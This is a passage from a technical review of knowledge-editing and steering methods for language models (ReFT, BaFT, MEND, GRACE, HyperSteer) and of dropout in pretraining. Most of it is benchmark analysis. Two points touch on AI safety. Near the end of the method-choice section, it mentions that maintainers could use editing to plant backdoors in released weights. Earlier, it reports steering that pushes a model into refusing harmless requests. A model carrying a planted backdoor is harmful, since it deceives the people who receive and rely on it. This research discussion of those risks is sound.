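The bound does not depend on the rank of the edit, so a larger rank does not remove the spillover. A more distant target makes it worse, since the bound rises from 1 to 2 when D goes from 5 to 8. But the theorem covers only near neighbours. In the example, the guaranteed shift is 5 minus twice the neighbour's distance from the edited fact, which reaches zero at a distance of 2.5. Facts further away may still move, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

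### How realistic the assumptions are

Because ReFT's edits have a low rank, the generality condition requires the target's ball to be at least as large as the original one. If a paraphrase differs from the edit prompt along one of the many directions on which H has no effect, the edit moves both by the same amount and they stay equally far apart. For example, if ε₀ is 1 and εₜ is 0.5, a paraphrase 0.9 away from the prompt can end up 0.9 away from the target, outside the target's ball. The edit then fails the generality condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

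There is no strong reason to expect the target's ball to be that large. Pretraining produced h₀, whereas t comes from a training run that stops after 40 steps, or earlier if the loss falls below 0.01, and nothing in that run pushes t towards the middle of a stable region.

Recent work on steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden representations to change its behaviour, suggests that an edit can at least reach such a region. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that representations from real text lie in separate basins, and that later layers tend to pull disturbed representations back towards natural ones. Moving a representation into the "refusal" basin at a single token position was enough to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request. Steering towards Chinese worked better when they adjusted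 the strength for each input so that the representation landed in the Chinese basin. The model then produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength. They didn't test edits to facts, so the relative size of the two balls remains unknown.

The assumption of a stable ball has a weaker basis than its citation suggests. Liu and colleagues take it from *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), where the ball is part of an editing method. GRACE stores the representation of each edited prompt with a replacement vector and a radius, and it uses the replacement only when a new prompt's representation falls within that radius. The user chooses the initial radius, and GRACE enlarges or shrinks it as more edits arrive. The radius doesn't measure how far a representation can move before the model loses a fact.

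Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) provide better support in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as the last word, and gradually moved the representation after the first layer from that of one prompt to that of the other. The model's output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. In untrained models it changed almost linearly, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Gemma models were an exception. The stable regions, where the output hardly changes, concern the next token rather than facts, and the researchers did not measure their size directly.

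Such regions probably extend farther in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated representations in different directions and measured how much the output changed. By one measure, the most sensitive direction produced about 70 times the response of the least sensitive one. In six models, directions for concepts such as gender or wealth disturbed later layers more easily than mixtures of two such directions did.

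The assumption can be true even if the region where the model's answer stays the same is uneven, because a ball still fits inside it. But the most sensitive direction then limits the ball's radius, which weakens the theorem's conclusion. The proof shows only that the unrelated representation leaves its ball. If it leaves in an insensitive direction, it may still be well inside the region, so the answer may not change.

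Paraphrases also often lie far from the edit prompt. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) compared each edit prompt's distance from a paraphrase with its distance from an unrelated prompt with similar wording, for 500 CounterFact edits. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In the second layer, the unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase in 11 per cent of cases for Llama-2-7b and 46 per cent for T5-small, and the share was higher in the middle layers. In these cases, no ball centred on the edit prompt can include the paraphrase and exclude the unrelated prompt.

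In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in the vectors inside LLaMA-2's MLP layers. Rephrasing generally reduced an adjusted similarity score from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random pairs, while the vectors for different names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Kobe Bryant", overlapped. So an edit that satisfies the theorem's generality condition may still miss many real paraphrases.

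The theorem explains why a single linear rule has trouble separating close neighbours, but we can't use it to predict how many answers an edit will change in a real model.

### BaFT: a separate weight for each direction

Liu and colleagues' remedy is BaFT (basis-level representation fine-tuning). It keeps ReFT's directions but multiplies the change along each one by a weight that depends on the input:

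Φ(h) = h + Σₖ gₖ(h) rₖ(aₖ · h + bₖ − rₖ · h)

Here rₖ and aₖ are the k-th rows of R and W, and the weight gₖ(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that a logistic regression computes from h. If every weight is 1, BaFT is identical to ReFT. Otherwise the function is not linear, so the first step of the proof fails.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the edit that adds 5 is multiplied by a weight of 1 for the edit prompt and its paraphrase, but by 0.05 for the unrelated fact. The unrelated fact then moves only from 1.5 to 1.75 and stays inside its ball. In practice, success depends on whether the logistic regression can tell the prompts apart.

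Weighting each direction separately also had a practical reason. When Liu and colleagues trained rank-12 ReFT edits, some directions contributed almost nothing, and the number of such directions varied with the kind of knowledge.

Training adds two terms to ReFT's usual loss. The load-balancing term is

L_bal = Σₖ (ḡₖ − ḡ)² / ((r − 1)ḡ)

where ḡₖ is the average weight of direction k over the current and past edits, and ḡ is the average over all r directions. With two directions whose average weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the term is 0.36, and with equal weights it is zero. Without it, training might use the same few directions for every edit, which would turn BaFT into a smaller version of ReFT.

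The locality term needs examples of unrelated prompts. It adds up three penalties:

- max(0, g(h₁) − α), which keeps the weights for an unrelated prompt below α;
- max(0, β − g(h₀)), which keeps the weights for the edit prompt above β;
- max(0, γ − (g_max(h₀) − g_max(h₁))), which keeps the largest weights of the two prompts at least γ apart.

For LLaMA 2, α was 0.01, β was 0.05 and γ was 0.02. All three penalties are zero if the unrelated prompt has weights of at most 0.01 and the edit prompt has weights of at least 0.05. A fivefold difference in the weights is therefore enough, and BaFT doesn't have to switch the edit fully on for one prompt and off for the other.

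### Single edits

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They placed rank-12 interventions in four layers, at the last three prompt tokens and, unlike the original ReFT, at every answer token. For ReFT, they used the BaFT code with all weights fixed at 1.

The baselines include the locate-then-edit methods ROME and MEMIT. ROME makes a rank-1 change in one layer, chosen by causal tracing, which tests where restoring a hidden representation brings back the right answer. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers.

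The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7b-chat on recent Wikidata facts, deliberately false Wikidata facts, and corrections to invented biographies (WikiBio). "Implied facts" is the share of correct answers to questions that follow from the edit.

| Method | Recent: edit prompt | Recent: implied facts | Recent: locality | False facts: locality | WikiBio: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
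| ROME | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| MEMIT | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| ReFT | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BaFT | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

ReFT preserved more unrelated answers than any of the weight-editing methods, even though the theorem identifies a weakness in its formula. The scores for AdaLoRA, ROME and MEMIT come from an earlier paper, but Liu and colleagues ran these methods themselves on LLaMA 3. There, ReFT also had the highest locality on recent facts, at 0.62 against 0.49 for ROME.

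BaFT improved on ReFT's locality in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. These datasets contain no unrelated prompts for training, so Liu and colleagues left out the locality term. The gain therefore shows fairly clearly what input-dependent weights achieve without that term. If the linear form of the update were the main cause of spillover, removing that form should have helped more, unless the weights can't learn from the edit prompt alone which prompts the edit should leave unaffected.

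ConvSent, a dataset for changing a model's sentiment towards a topic, was used to test behavioural edits. On LLaMA 2, ReFT and BaFT both scored 1.00, while the weight-editing methods scored between 0.45 and 0.50. On LLaMA 3 the advantage disappeared, with ReFT at 0.98, BaFT at 0.96, ROME at 0.98 and AdaLoRA at 1.00. These scores measured only whether the edit succeeded, so they don't show whether it spilled over.

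### A thousand edits in a row

Long sequences of edits are a harder test because every new edit trains the same intervention again. For zsRE, Liu and colleagues added methods that keep edits in a separate memory, including GRACE and WISE. WISE edits a copy of an MLP layer's weights and uses a learned threshold to decide whether each prompt runs through the copy or the original. They also ran a light version of WISE with an eighth of the trainable parameters. The table shows the results after 1,000 single edits to LLaMA-2-7b.

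| Method | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE, light | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| WISE, full | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| ReFT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| BaFT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

ReFT's locality fell from 0.94 after one edit to 0.88 after 10, 0.83 after 100 and 0.73 after 1,000. Its success on the edit prompts fell faster, from 1.00 to 0.58. Edits therefore interfere with each other even though the model's weights don't change, because each new fact can overwrite earlier ones in the intervention. The damage is milder than with ROME, whose repeated weight changes left the model useless.

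BaFT's locality stayed at 0.97 or 0.98 throughout, but it lost earlier edits about as quickly as ReFT did. Its final score on edit prompts was 0.50 on LLaMA 3, against ReFT's 0.48, and 0.48 on Gemma, against ReFT's 0.50. Full WISE did better on all three measures for LLaMA 2, although those figures also come from an earlier paper and WISE trains many more parameters.

MEMIT's collapse is largely due to making edits one at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, MEMIT made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J together and succeeded on 96.7 per cent of edit prompts, compared with 19.4 per cent for MEND. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect with 100 edits to LLaMA 2, where MEMIT scored 0.25 when they made the edits one at a time and 0.87 when they made them in batches of 10. But after 1,000 edits in batches of 50, MEMIT scored 0.03, while ReFT scored 0.60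 with a locality of 0.74, and BaFT scored 0.62 with a locality of 0.92.

The locality figures need some caution because, as Rizwan and colleagues point out, zsRE's unrelated prompts share neither wording nor meaning with the edits. A method that can recognise edit prompts at all should easily avoid changing the answers to unrelated ones. These prompts also make zsRE a poor test of the theorem, which concerns close neighbours. ReFT's drop to 0.73 is spillover onto distant facts, which the theorem doesn't predict.

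General ability seemed to suffer less. After 100 zsRE edits, LLaMA 2 with ReFT or BaFT still answered 77 per cent of questions correctly on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the same as before editing. ROME reduced the score to 50 per cent and AdaLoRA to 48, about what guessing would give. But a two-choice test is coarse, and smaller disturbances may not change the score.

MEND does not appear in Liu and colleagues' tables. They excluded methods that need a large separate dataset or an additional trained model, and MEND's editor needs both. The results compare ReFT with methods that edit weights, but they give no direct evidence on whether ReFT edits facts better or worse than MEND.

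### How much the locality term contributes

BaFT differs from ReFT in its formula and training, so Liu and colleagues tested the changes separately with 100 zsRE edits to LLaMA 2.

| Version | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| One shared weight for all directions | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| A weight for each direction | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| One shared weight, with the locality term | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
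| A weight for each direction, with the locality term (BaFT) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Separate weights alone raised locality by 0.02. That is no larger than the gap between ReFT's score on edit prompts after 100 edits in this table (0.76) and in the main results (0.78). Adding the locality term brought locality to 0.98. Most of BaFT's advantage in long sequences therefore seems to come from training on examples of what not to change, which ReFT never received.

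The locality term lowered success on edit prompts less with separate weights (from 0.77 to 0.73) than with one shared weight (from 0.74 to 0.67). This supports the idea that BaFT can suppress some directions for unrelated prompts and keep the rest of the edit. In another test, the weights were much lower for unrelated prompts than for new facts and their paraphrases, and BaFT spread the edits evenly over all its directions.

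An obvious missing test is ReFT with its own locality penalty. Liu and colleagues defined their locality term on the weights, so it can't apply to ReFT, but ReFT could use a penalty on changes to the model's output, like the divergence term in MEND's training. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of ReFT's spillover comes from its linear form and how much from its training.

The trade-off also returned with a larger BaFT. With interventions in every layer and a rank of 16, success on edit prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and on paraphrases from 0.68 to 0.73, but locality fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Increasing the rank further did not help.

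### Switching the edit off for unrelated prompts

A stricter remedy is to apply an edit only when a prompt seems to be about the edited fact. The method in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* trains a separate intervention for every fact, so new edits can't overwrite old ones. A router selects the intervention whose stored representation has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's representation. If that similarity is below a threshold, the model runs unedited. Even after many edits, the router still matched most paraphrases to the right intervention.

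With a router of this kind, the theorem no longer applies, because the edit is no longer one linear function for all prompts. Generality and locality still conflict, but the balance between them now depends on the choice of threshold. GRACE is at one extreme, with perfect locality but a score of 0.08 on paraphrases. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this pattern to a very small radius. A larger radius would apply the edit to more paraphrases, but also to prompts like the one about Portsmouth.

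PENME trains a small network that maps representations into a new space, where paraphrases lie close to the edit and similarly worded unrelated prompts lie further away. On Llama-2-7b, the share of cases in which an unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was fell from 11 per cent to zero. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, PENME scored 0.91 on paraphrases and 0.87 on locality, whereas GRACE scored 0.002 and 0.997.

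Training PENME requires paraphrases and unrelated prompts, and BaFT's locality term also requires unrelated prompts. When Rizwan and colleagues trained PENME's network on 2,000 other CounterFact examples and then froze it, paraphrase success on CounterFact fell to 0.82, but locality did not change. On zsRE, whose questions differ from the training examples, paraphrase success fell from 0.97 to 0.79 and locality from 0.99 to 0.72.

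## Scope, cost and permanence of the two kinds of edit

Edits to weights and edits to hidden representations both add something to a vector the model computes as it runs. Writing both in this form shows which tokens each one affects and when a representation edit can be turned into a weight edit.

### One equation for both

MEND subtracts a sum of outer products from a weight matrix, called M here because LoReFT already has a W. For an input v, the edited matrix gives

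(M − α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ)v = Mv − α Σₜ δ̃ₜ(ũₜ · v)

The sum runs over the tokens of the edit example, but v can come from any token of any later prompt. LoReFT turns h into h + Rᵀ(W − R)h + Rᵀb. Both are cases of

y′ = y + m(Ax + c)

where m is 1 at the token positions that the edit changes and 0 everywhere else.

| Term | MEND | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| y, the vector that changes | The output of an edited matrix, Mv | The hidden representation, h |
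| x, what the correction depends on | The input to that matrix, v | h itself |
| A | −α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ | Rᵀ(W − R) |
| c | 0 | Rᵀb |
| m = 1 | At every position | At chosen positions |

MEND's nonlinear editor network runs only once, when someone makes the edit. After that, ũ and δ̃ are fixed, so doubling v doubles the correction. LoReFT's R, W and b are also fixed after training, and its correction is linear apart from the constant c. Neither correction is linear in the prompt as a whole, because the model's other layers are nonlinear.

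Because MEND's edit is linear, it can shift some outputs in the opposite direction from the one intended. In the earlier 2×2 example, with ũ = (−1, 2), the edit prompt's output shifted by (−0.15, 0.3). An input of (3, 0) has a dot product of −3 with ũ, so its output shifts by (0.15, −0.3), the reverse of the edit. A token is unaffected only if its corrections cancel or its input is perpendicular to every pseudo-activation. Few real inputs will meet either condition exactly, so MEND depends on training to keep the unwanted shifts small.

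LoReFT directly edits only a few token positions. With two prefix and two suffix tokens, an intervention in one layer changes four vectors in a 1,000-token prompt, whereas a MEND edit to six matrices changes 6,000, one per matrix for each token. Attention in later layers then spreads LoReFT's changes to other tokens. At the four edited positions, LoReFT adds c even when A maps the representation to zero, but MEND adds nothing to an input orthogonal to its pseudo-activations. This difference is probably smaller in practice, because hidden representations tend to share a large common component, and a MEND edit that responds to this component acts much like adding a constant vector.

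### When an intervention can become part of the weights

Suppose a LoReFT intervention acts at every position, directly on the output of a linear layer, y = Mv + a, where a is the layer's bias. With H = Rᵀ(W − R), the edited output is

y′ = (I + H)(Mv + a) + c = (I + H)Mv + (I + H)a + c

Applying the intervention h → (I + H)h + c to the output of a linear layer, Mx + a, gives another linear layer, with weights (I + H)M and bias (I + H)a + c. An engineer can save these in place of the old ones and delete the intervention. The weight change, HM, has a rank no higher than that of H. If the original layer has no bias, the engineer has to add one.

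For example, let M have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), with no bias, and let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 2. M maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 4), and the intervention replaces the first entry with 4 + 2, giving (6, 4). Folding gives a matrix whose rows are both (3, 1) and a bias of (2, 0). Together they map (1, 1) to (4, 4) + (2, 0), which is also (6, 4).

An intervention that acts only at chosen positions cannot be folded into a weight matrix. Two tokens can reach a layer with the same vector, one at an edited position and one not. The matrix would give both the same output, but the intervention requires different ones.

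An edit that multiplies the hidden state h by I + H generally can't be folded into the weights if it acts on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. *ReFT* describes this stream as "weightless", which is why LoRA can't act on it directly. After a block, h is the old sum plus the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. An engineer can multiply the matrices that produce the new outputs by I + H, but the block applies no matrix to the old sum, so it has no weights that could hold that part of the correction. Changing all the earlier layers would alter the vectors that those layers read from one another.

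The constant part, c, is an exception. If H is zero and the edit acts at every position, adding c to the bias of the MLP's last matrix has exactly the same effect as adding it to the residual stream. The constant vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained for each layer could be made permanent this way.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether representation edits can learn everything that weight edits can. Linear algebra gives part of the answer for a single weight matrix M. An intervention on the output can copy a weight change ΔM if some matrix H satisfies HM = ΔM. The first matrix in an MLP layer widens the vector, so different inputs normally give different outputs and such an H exists. The last matrix narrows the vector, so different inputs can give the same output. A weight change can separate those inputs, but an intervention that receives only the output cannot. An edit to the residual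 stream after the layer can use more information, because the stream also contains the vector that entered the layer.

### What each method costs

| | MEND | ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed beforehand | A large set of sample edits, about 68,000 for GPT models | None, although choosing layers and positions may take trial runs |
| Preparation time | Under a day on one GPU in 2021 | None |
| Time per edit | One forward and one backward pass, plus the editor network | About 8 to 11 seconds on a V100 GPU |
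| Stored size | About 1.2 million numbers for a ten-token edit to GPT-J | 393,264 numbers for Llama 2 or Llama 3 |
| Cost at inference | None | A small calculation at each edited position |
| Removal | Subtract the saved change or restore the old weights | Switch off the intervention |
| Access required | Weights and gradients while making the edit | Gradients during training, and hidden representations whenever the model runs |
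| Who can strip it from a released model | Anyone who also has the original weights | Anyone who runs the model, unless the edit is folded in |

Over 100 edits, Liu and colleagues found that ReFT took an average of 10.99 seconds per edit on Llama 2, 9.33 on Llama 3 and 7.79 on Gemma. Their rank-12 interventions in four layers have 4 × (2 × 12 × 4,096 + 12) = 393,264 parameters for the Llama models, and 294,960 for Gemma, whose vectors have 3,072 entries instead of 4,096. At two bytes per parameter, each set takes up less than a megabyte.

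MEND's formula gives an estimate of how much storage an edit needs. Each token adds one ũ and one δ̃ for every edited matrix. GPT-J's MLP matrices connect vectors of 4,096 and 16,384 entries, so each pair has 20,480 numbers. An edit with ten tokens and six matrices therefore requires storing 6 × 10 × 20,480 = 1,228,800 numbers, while saving the six edited matrices in full would require about 400 million.

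In the same timings, fine-tuning one MLP layer was slightly faster than ReFT on Llama 2, at 9.73 seconds, but took about 50 per cent longer than ReFT on Gemma, at 11.95 seconds. ROME took 27 seconds on Llama 2, and the light version of WISE took 58.

Each MEND edit should be quicker than a ReFT edit, since it takes a single step where ReFT takes up to 40. But MEND's editor has to be trained first, and a day of training is long enough for nearly 8,000 ReFT edits at 11 seconds each. If training takes most of a day, MEND saves time overall only after thousands of edits, and its editor stops working long before that when the edits accumulate in one model. MEND is more likely to save time for someone making single edits to many separate copies of the same model. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that one editor could in theory work with several base models, which would spread the training time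 over more edits. The comparison is rough because the two sets of timings come from different GPUs and models.

In theory, ReFT adds very little computation at inference. Four rank-12 interventions need about 393,000 multiplications per edited position, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 7 billion to process one token. The actual delay may be larger, because the program has to interrupt the model's normal computation. Liu and colleagues also edited every answer token, so in their set-up the added computation grows with the length of the answer.

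A whole intervention is easy to remove, but a single fact within it may not be. If one intervention has learned 1,000 facts, switching it off removes them all. Using a separate intervention for each fact avoids this. Subtracting one MEND edit from a sequence has a different problem, because the editor computed the later edits with that edit in place.

### Behavioural edits compared with prompting

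Prompting can also change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and representation methods make Gemma-2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. Each test setting used 500 concepts, and each trained method received up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

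The comparison included a new rank-1 method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w for both detecting and adding a concept. The detection score for a token is aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w). During training, ReFT-r1 multiplies w by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text and adds the result to every token. The loss rewards the desired answer and penalises detection scores outside the top k. After training, the method adds αw at every position, where α is a chosen strength. A developer could fold this edit into a bias once α is fixed, by the argument above.

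| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The average covers two layers in each model, except for full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tested only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts. "Difference in means" adds the difference between the average representation of text with the concept and that of text without it. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express hidden representations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Steering with it means strengthening one of those features.

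Wu and colleagues conclude that representation steering performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. That conclusion depends on their counting LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits representations. LoReFT came second overall, ahead of LoRA in every setting. The weak results came mostly from methods that add one fixed direction everywhere. With these methods, increasing the steering strength α always made the model follow instructions less well, and in the earlier layers too large an α also reduced how well the output expressed the concept.

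Prompting improved most with the larger model, and its lead over LoReFT grew from almost nothing to about 0.3. Today's models follow instructions much better than either Gemma model, so prompting's lead may be larger now.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for sparse autoencoders, arguing that the original test often relied on poor feature labels. They matched features to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering then scored about the same as LoRA had in the benchmark, though still below prompting.

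The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. Better labels seem to explain part of the improvement, since steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched the concept but that the judging model scored zero, which casts some doubt on all the benchmark's scores. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

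### Editor networks that produce interventions

MEND's approach of training an editor once also works for representation edits, if the editor network outputs an intervention instead of a weight change. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained this kind of editor on about 16,000 requests, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax".

The editor is a trainable copy of the language model with some of its later layers removed. It works as follows.

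1. The base model processes the user's prompt, and the program keeps the hidden representations from one layer.
2. The editor reads the text of the request. At each of its layers, attention also lets it draw on the base model's representations.
3. The editor's last hidden representation passes through a small MLP, which outputs a single vector Δ.
4. The base model generates its answer with Δ added at every token position in the chosen layer.

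In the common equation, A is zero and c becomes Δ, which is the same at every position but can differ from prompt to prompt. Δ depends non-linearly on the prompt, so the editor could in principle output a vector close to zero for a prompt that the edit should leave alone. Sun and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that editing every position may cause unwanted effects.

The experiments compared this design with two simpler ones. In the first, the editor receives only the request, and in the second it also receives the prompt as text. "Seen" requests appeared in the editor's training, but the user prompts in the test did not.

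| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Editor sees the request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Editor also reads the prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Editor also sees hidden representations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The full editor matched prompting on requests seen in training but did worse than prompting on unseen ones. With the 2B model, it still scored 0.608 on unseen requests, higher than the 0.509 of ReFT-r1, which trains separately on each request. The score on unseen requests rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training requests, so each further gain needs several times more data.

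An editor that sees only the request produces one constant vector, which a developer could fold into a bias and keep. The full editor's vector changes with the prompt, so the editor has to stay attached and run for each new prompt. The editor for the 2B model had 20 layers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training takes far more computation than for ReFT-r1, and that the method needs access to the model's internals, which prompting does not. They tested concepts and styles of answer, not corrections to facts, so HyperSteer shows that the combination works for behaviour, but we don't know whether it could replace MEND.

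### Choosing a method

No study seems to have compared MEND and ReFT using the same model, edits and scoring. The dropout study in the next section used both methods, but under different protocols. Any recommendation therefore has to combine results from separate experiments with what follows from the equations.

For one factual correction, ReFT is the easier choice if nobody has trained a MEND editor for the model. ReFT needs no sample edits and takes seconds. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it also preserved more unrelated answers than ROME, MEMIT or AdaLoRA. If an editor already exists, MEND makes the change in one step, and the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs. It is unknown which of the two would generalise better to new wordings.

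Neither MEND nor a single ReFT intervention is suitable for thousands of corrections. MEND failed completely on long sequences of edits, and a single ReFT intervention lost about 40 per cent of its edits after 1,000. Batched fine-tuning has the best evidence at this scale, but the developer must be able to store all the facts and train on them repeatedly. If individual facts must stay removable, it is more practical to use a separate intervention for each fact and a router to select the right one, although this needs extra storage and the router makes some errors.

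Prompting is usually the best first step for a reversible change in behaviour, because it scored highest on the benchmark and needs no access to the model's internals. LoReFT is a reasonable next step when users can override the prompt or the model tends to stop following it. *ReFT* reports training Llama-2 7B to follow instructions in 18 minutes on 1,000 examples with one A100 GPU, and the trained edit took up about 1 megabyte. There is much less reason to use MEND for this. Mitchell and colleagues proposed using it to reduce toxic output but left that to future work.

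If a developer releases a model's weights and wants a correction to last, the edit has to be in those weights, through MEND, fine-tuning or a folded intervention. A recipient can remove a separate intervention by not loading it. This follows from how the methods work, and none of these studies tested whether recipients could remove an edit. Even a weight edit offers limited protection, because anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other to recover the edit, and anyone with only the edited version can still fine-tune it. Permanence can also harm the recipient. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model's maintainers could use editing to plant backdoors, and a recipient without the original weights would have nothing to compare the released model with.

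## Pretraining with and without dropout, tested with both methods

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with and without dropout and then edited them with MEND and ReFT. Most editing studies instead compare methods on a given pretrained model. MEND worked slightly better on the models trained without dropout, while ReFT showed no significant difference. Liu et al. suggest that dropout makes a model store facts redundantly. If so, editing can reveal something about how pretraining arranges knowledge. The result is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports this explanation.

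### What dropout does

Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024), which tested dropout in small language models, writes it as a product taken entry by entry:

Dropout(x) = m ⊙ x

Each entry of the mask m is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. The program draws a new mask for every training example and layer. Common software libraries then divide the masked activations by 1 − p, which keeps the average activation the same. With p = 0.25, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) turns the vector (2, −1, 4, 3) into (2.67, −1.33, 0, 4). After training, the program switches dropout off.

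Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says that dropout prevents features from co-adapting. Co-adapted neurons are useful only in combination with particular others. For example, one neuron might regularly overshoot while another learns to correct it. Dropout can switch off either neuron at any training step, so this arrangement keeps failing, and training favours neurons that are useful alongside many others.

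A small calculation shows how this could spread a fact over several neurons. Suppose two neurons both have the value 1 on some prompt, and the output w₁ + w₂ should also be 1. Without dropout, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good. With dropout, the expected squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (p / (1 − p))(w₁² + w₂²)

The second term comes from the random masks. At p = 0.1 it adds 0.111 to the error for (1, 0) but only 0.056 for (0.5, 0.5). Dropout therefore favours the even split, in which losing one neuron removes half the answer.

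### Why a single pass over the data leads to little overfitting

Overfitting is mainly a problem when a model sees the same examples many times. Large language models usually make only one pass, or epoch, over their training text. Each step's training loss therefore comes from text the model has not yet trained on, so it is close to the loss on new text. Dropout then has almost no overfitting to prevent, but its noise still makes the text harder to learn.

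Image classifiers show the same pattern. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that the best dropout rate fell to zero when the dataset was large enough or the model small enough. Typical rates have also fallen over time, from 0.5 in the original work to 0.1 in BERT. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline in large language models. GPT-3 still used dropout in pretraining, PaLM used it only for fine-tuning, and the documentation for LLaMA-style models no longer explicitly mentions using it. The paper notes that dropout can still help when data is scarce and training makes several passes over it.

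### Effects on the models before editing

Liu, Bauer and Manning tested this in single-epoch pretraining. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, along with two autoregressive Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They varied the dropout rate and compared the models on four kinds of test:

- language modelling, which measures how well a model predicts text;
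- BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one;
- SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage;
- MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

Performance on all four improved when they left dropout out of pretraining.

They also tested early dropout, which uses dropout only at the start of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues had proposed it for models that underfit, or have not learned their training data well enough. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout made the gradients from different batches of images point in more similar directions and brought them closer to the gradient for the whole dataset. For a small vision transformer, dropout reduced the average directional error by 13.6 per cent over the first 1,500 steps. The same kind of model reached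 an accuracy of 73.9 per cent without dropout, 67.9 with dropout throughout and 74.3 with early dropout.

By their working definition, a model underfits if it does better without dropout. The language models in the 2025 study meet this definition, so early dropout should have helped them, but they did worse with it than with no dropout. The image models had only 5 to 20 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million images over many passes, so the benefit may not carry over to a single pass over text. The evidence from language models is also mixed. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, the *STLM Engineering Report* found that a decreasing dropout rate worked better in pretraining and an increasing one worked better in fine-tuning.

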